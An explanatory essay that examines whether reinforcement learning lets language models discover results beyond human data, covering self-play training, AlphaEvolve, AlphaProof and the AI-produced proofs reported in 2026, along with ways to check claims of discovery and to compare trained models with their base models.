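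Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model this way raised its average benchmark score from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming and from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics. The larger gain in mathematics is surprising because the model had practised only on code. Some of that gain may reflect abilities the model already had, since Qwen2.5 models can improve a lot in mathematics even when trained with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B improved much less, by about three points across both subjects.

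*R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, has no interpreter to check its answers. A model called the Challenger writes mathematics questions, and a second copy, the Solver, answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer then counts as correct. If a share *q* of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's main reward is

$$1 - 2\left|q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, and a separate penalty discourages repeated questions. Training raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.5 percentage points. But as the questions got harder, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

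R-Zero shows that removing human data doesn't by itself remove inherited error. Suppose the Solver gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a vote among ten attempts, the wrong answer wins about 63% of the time, the right answer wins 17% of the time, and the rest are ties, so training will usually reinforce the mistake. This is the flat-Earth problem with the model's own majority in place of the human one. *Absolute Zero* avoids this problem by running code to check answers, but that only works for questions that someone can express as a program.

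Later work has addressed the problem by adding back some human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, a December 2025 follow-up to *R-Zero*, reports that unguided self-play often levels off quickly or makes the model worse. Its method gives the Challenger a small number of human-written examples and mixes some into training. With this method, Qwen3-8B-Base scored three points higher in mathematics than with R-Zero, and about the same as a model trained on 20 times as much human data.

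Also in December 2025, a team at Meta applied self-play to real software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One model learns to put bugs into existing programs and repair them, with tests to check the repairs. It gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and did better than a comparison model trained on bug reports and tests written by people. The model needed no human descriptions of the bugs, but it practised on programs that people had written.

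Sutton is sceptical of synthetic data in general, but according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'*, the limits he describes concern models of people and physical systems rather than generated training examples as such. A programming exercise is closer to Go than to either of these, because the interpreter produces the very result the exercise is about.

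### Which kinds of human data have researchers removed?

"Zero" means something different in each of these projects. It can mean no human demonstrations, no human-written tasks, or no pre-training on human text, and evidence about the effect of removing one doesn't establish the effect of removing another.

| System | Human demonstrations after pre-training | Human-written practice problems | Pre-training on human text |
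|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, rewritten from R1-Zero's answers | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute Zero | No | No | Yes |
| R-Zero | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, not language) | No | No | No |

The first two kinds of data have proved less necessary than many people assumed, at least in mathematics and programming. Systems trained without them still improved, but this doesn't show that leaving the data out helped them discover *more*. Showing that would require giving the same RL to models with and without the human data, then comparing them on problems that neither could solve at the start.

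All the language systems in the table were pre-trained on human data. AlphaGo Zero used no human data, but it had the advantages of a closed game. In the closest language experiment, by Abdulsalam and colleagues, the network had never read human text. It still needed useful pre-training before RL, but a computer program could generate the data for it.

Developers could try to replace human text with generated data instead of starting reinforcement learning from random weights. A program can produce unlimited correct examples of arithmetic or programming, but for history or medicine it would first need a source of facts, and most of those facts are available only because people observed them and wrote them down.

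## Have trained models found solutions no human had written?

They have, at least in mathematics. By the end of November 2026, AI systems had produced proofs of several famous open problems, and outside groups had certified one of them, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The language models behind these proofs were first trained on human text, so that training did not limit them to results people had already written down. RL's contribution is much harder to judge because the companies have not published the comparison that would show it.

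### How to check a claim of discovery

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions that people had already published. Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those solutions. Weil deleted the post, although GPT-5's literature search had been useful.

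A claim of discovery therefore needs a correct result, a literature search that finds no earlier version, and a statement of what people contributed. GPT-5's solutions do not qualify because the literature already contained them. The statement is needed because a result can be correct and new even when its main idea came from someone who typed it into the prompt.

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. A person still has to confirm that the theorem stated in the file is the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the file had "two odd numbers" instead of "two primes", Lean would accept a very easy proof that didn't settle the conjecture.

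We learn little from a literature search unless people have tried the problem, because nobody will have published an answer to a question that nobody had asked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model itself generated some of the questions it answered in October 2026, partly because they were so specific.

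Choosing a list of problems in advance reduces this worry and also reveals failures. Suppose a list contains 100 open problems and a model solves two of them within a fixed budget. Announcing only those two solutions would hide 98 failures. Some real successes have come without a count of the problems attempted. For example, Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* (2026) mentions an internal OpenAI model's solution to an Erdős problem from 1946.

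### Search around a fixed model

Some discoveries involve no further training. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that improves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs. Gemini language models propose changes, the function scores each new version, and the system shows good versions to the models in later requests. The models' weights never change, so the system can find only what the models propose when shown earlier results.

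The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement was a faster way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square grids of numbers). The standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers.

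| Method | Multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices | Also works when the entries are matrices |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Yes |
| Winograd (1968) | 48 | No |
| Strassen, used twice (1969) | 49 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Yes |

As the table shows, 48 was not a new number. Shmuel Winograd had reached it with products such as

$$(x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1)=x_1x_2+x_1y_1+y_2x_2+y_2y_1$$

To compute *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂, Winograd starts with (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) and subtracts *x*₁*x*₂ and *y*₂*y*₁, which he computes once and reuses for other entries. This leaves *y*₂*x*₂ in place of *x*₂*y*₂. The two are equal for ordinary numbers but not, in general, for matrices, so his method can't treat a large matrix as a grid of smaller ones. AlphaEvolve's method can, and for matrices with about a million rows (4¹⁰), using it at every level takes about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's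 method. Winograd's method also uses 48 multiplications, so AlphaEvolve's advance was that its method works on grids of matrices, not that it reached 48.

Mathematicians judge a method for multiplying very large matrices by its exponent, the power of the matrix size at which the work grows. Strassen's method has an exponent of about 2.81 and AlphaEvolve's about 2.79, but other methods, too cumbersome for practical use, already had exponents below 2.38. In November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page preprint claiming that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4 (2.25). Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that the proof comes with only a partial machine check.

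DeepMind's team also tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered. Results got worse when the system could not build on earlier programs and when it used only a small language model, so both the search and the model's knowledge contributed. The Gemini models had gone through RL before the project began, and the team did not repeat the experiments with versions trained without RL.

### Reinforcement learning on the target problem

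Other systems keep training while they work on a problem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, the theorem prover that Silver and Sutton cite. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, which checks them, so its reward is exact. When it can't solve a hard problem, it generates many variants, such as special cases and related statements, and practises on them with RL. Some variants are easy enough to produce rewards when the original produces none, like the five-step problem in the earlier example.

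At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, taking up to three days on a problem. The problem setters already knew the answers, so these proofs don't go beyond what humans had solved. But they show that a system can overcome a low initial success rate if it can make its own easier problems.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea on problems where nobody knew the best answer. One was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two groups of equal size and subtracting every number in the second group from every number in the first. The aim is to find the split whose most common difference occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce −2 twice,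 while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four different results, so the second split is better.

For large *n*, mathematicians measure the count of the most common difference as a share of *n*. The best human construction reached 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve lowered this to 0.380924. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on this one problem and lowered it further to 0.380876. Their training favoured the best attempts over a good average, because setting a record takes only one success. It also started many attempts from good earlier solutions.

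They compared this with 25,600 separate attempts by the same model without the extra training. The best attempt reached 0.380906, already better than the human record. Plain sampling achieved about 40% of the improvement over that record, and the remaining 60% required RL combined with the reuse of earlier solutions. Few discovery projects have published a comparison like this. But the comparison doesn't show what a base model could do, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b with RL before releasing it.

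### General models and open problems

The most striking results of 2026 came from general models rather than models trained for one particular problem. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time.

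The version that the model solved allows an outside force to act on the fluid. If *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure and ν its viscosity, the equation for a fluid of constant density requires the force to be

$$f=\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u+\nabla p-\nu\,\Delta u$$

If we choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite and use this formula to work out the force, the force normally becomes infinite too, but the problem requires a smooth force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the model's solution is a shrinking vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. The terms on the right become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

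About 10,000 copies of the model worked together on the problem and found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. They wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to produce and check a version in Lean.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the written paper and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. There is therefore better evidence that a solution exists than that any particular written account of it is correct.

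Mathematicians who accept the result have also found it hard to use. James Maynard, of Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. This doesn't make the proof less novel, but it makes its novelty harder to judge, because someone has to find the ideas in 166 dense pages before comparing them with earlier ones.

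### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 results that the same unreleased model had produced. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company says a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt (reported in Slashdot: *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

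*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions of special cases for another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims to have fully solved roughly 6% of them. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026).

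Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a system like AlphaEvolve might find by trying many candidates until one works. Most of the other results are general proofs, which have to cover every case, so trial and error alone can't produce them.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, 2026). These 17 papers are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because experts had read few of the manuscripts by then.

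About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. According to Infobae, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland worries more about the rest. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An error in one result can also affect others that depend on it. The model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, a famous question about which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results that were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

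By contrast, Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, argues in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that a Lean proof certifies a result far beyond what journals normally demand. He has little patience for critics who point to small differences between a Lean file and the accompanying paper. His impatience is reasonable when the question is whether a theorem is true, but Hansen's finding shows that the differences can matter when the question is how the model proved it.

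### A verified proof idea: the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, certified the statement and proof as correct after running several independent checkers.

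The hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula predicts how many primes there are up to any number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the prediction is wrong by no more than roughly √*x*. For *x* = 10¹⁶, that is an error of at most about 100 million in a total of about 280 trillion.

Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov counted the solutions of equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1, keeping only remainders after division by a prime *p*. The number of solutions differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*. The square root plays the same role here as in the Riemann Hypothesis.

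Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions with the help of an extra polynomial. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, and a repeated zero counts several times. For example, (*x* − 1)³ has degree 3 and uses up all of its zeros at *x* = 1. Suppose one can build a polynomial, not zero everywhere, that has a zero of order *m* at each of the *N* points one wants to count. Then

$$mN\le D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le \frac{D}{m}$$

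If a polynomial has degree 120 and a zero of order 10 at every point, there can be at most 12 points. The hard part is making the order *m* large without making the degree *D* grow too much.

Stepanov used differentiation to prove that a zero has order *m*. Each differentiation of (*x* − 1)³ lowers the order of its zero at *x* = 1 by one, so you can differentiate repeatedly and check that the result is still zero there. Whole numbers have something like repeated zeros, since 12 is divisible by 2 twice, but differentiation doesn't work on them, so Stepanov's proof doesn't carry over directly to the ordinary primes.

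According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he found a substitute for differentiation, a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps. The overall plan was 57 years old, but by his account the steps that completed the proof came largely from the model.

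The certificate covers the Lean proof but not this description of it. Alpöge admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He had not published a readable proof when he announced the result. We can be confident that the proof goes beyond what humans had written, but we know much less about which of its ideas were new.

### Known ideas in new combinations

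When experts have traced the ideas in an AI-written proof, they have often found earlier human work. OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in the summer of 2026. One showed that some groups, a kind of algebraic object, lack a property called soficity that many mathematicians had studied. The proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

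Another of the ten was about packing balls in spaces with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, of Yeshiva University, says that its central argument first appeared in his 2016 paper and that OpenAI presented it as its own in the manuscript. Both cases differ from the mistake of October 2025 because the final theorems were new. But a literature search should look for the main ideas too, and both results look less original after such a search.

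In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved part of another Clay problem, that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists compared the Lean proof with the official problem and said in November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He thinks a solution to the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is probably still far off.

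Balaban's case suggests that some of these discoveries mostly required labour. People had the method but not the time or patience to carry it through 1,147 pages. Doing so is valuable and involves composition on a far larger scale than the toy experiments with two or three operations, but it doesn't show that a model can start a new line of research.

Other proofs differ more from what specialists were doing. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about two formulas for a grid of numbers. For the grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both formulas have an enormous number of terms, but the determinant can be computed quickly. The conjecture is that the permanent can't be computed comparably quickly using only additions and multiplications.

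Researchers in a well-known programme called Geometric Complexity Theory had worked for years on a central part of this question. Aaronson reports that neither proof uses it. As far as he could tell within a day, both compress the computation in some difficult way and finish with a diagonal argument, a very old technique that constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. If he is right, the models took a shorter route than specialists had planned, but still used some familiar tools.

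He also thinks the two companies' proofs look alike. Perhaps any strong enough model trained on the literature could have found this approach. But OpenAI released its proof later the same day, and the two teams may have known something about each other's work, so the resemblance is weak evidence of independent discovery.

### Who contributed what

Some researchers state clearly how much of the work people did, which lets readers weigh the result properly. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a faster method for the classic problem of connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they write that a version of Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention" and that they checked and simplified the work.

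OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work also describes human choices, some of which may have been decisive. Its researchers told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids always stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown. When agents solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They later used another program to collect each group's most useful insights, and prompted agents with them. These choices directed an expensive search towards the part that produced the proof, though they did not supply the proof itself.

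Unpublished human work is harder to trace. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, who were already working on related equations. According to Infobae, the pair accused the company of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this and says its people and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

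A literature search can't detect what people contribute by sharing unpublished findings with a model. Suppose some biologists have studied an enzyme for years without publishing anything, and they describe their findings to a language model. If the model then works out what the enzyme does, a search will find no earlier version, but the discovery won't be the model's alone. Assigning credit would require a record of what the biologists told the model and what the model added.

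### The missing comparison with the base model

Even a correct, new and fully documented result doesn't show that RL was responsible, because better pre-training, a larger network or more search during inference could also have produced it. OpenAI mentions no test of the pre-RL model in its announcements of the Navier–Stokes proof and the October results.

If a trained model solves each of 4,000 open problems in one attempt out of ten, its base model might have solved them in one attempt out of 10,000, or in one out of a trillion.

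| Model | Success rate per attempt | Problems solved with 1 attempt each | Problems solved with 10,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| After RL | 1 in 10 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Base model, first case | 1 in 10,000 | Probably none | About 2,500 |
| Base model, second case | 1 in a trillion | None | Almost certainly none |

In the first case, RL made rare discoveries common, which is sharpening, while in the second it enabled discoveries that nobody would otherwise have seen. Someone who knows only that the trained model solved 400 problems can't tell which case occurred.

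A fair test would give the base model the same tools, access to the literature and total computation as the trained model, and would use Lean to pick out correct proofs. The base model would probably need a little SFT first to use the tools. It should try all 4,000 problems, because a test on only those the trained model had solved would miss any that only the base model could solve. Experiments with smaller models have found many such problems.

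Such a test may be affordable for the October results. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If every attempt cost about as much, one run through all 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Repeating the Navier–Stokes effort would cost far more. That proof took about 130 billion tokens, whereas they roughly estimate that the average October result took 1 to 20 million.

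The October results narrow the possible explanations a little. If one agent produced almost all of them from one prompt, a huge group of agents wasn't necessary. But three hours of reasoning is still a long search. RL may have helped by making the model keep trying after failures, even if the base model already had most of the individual ideas.

It isn't clear which version of the model produced the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, and while the agents were working on the problem, it moved them to a version with more training. The company doesn't say how much of that training was RL.

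A test that needs less computation could focus on a single idea, though only the developers could run it. They would take a finished proof, show the base model everything before the key step, and count how often it produces that step. If it did so once in 1,000 attempts, RL probably made the model more likely to produce an idea it could already reach. If it never did so in a million attempts, RL would be a more likely source of the idea, though differences in wording could hide some successes. The test would favour the base model, which would be given the steps that the trained model wrote on the way to the idea.
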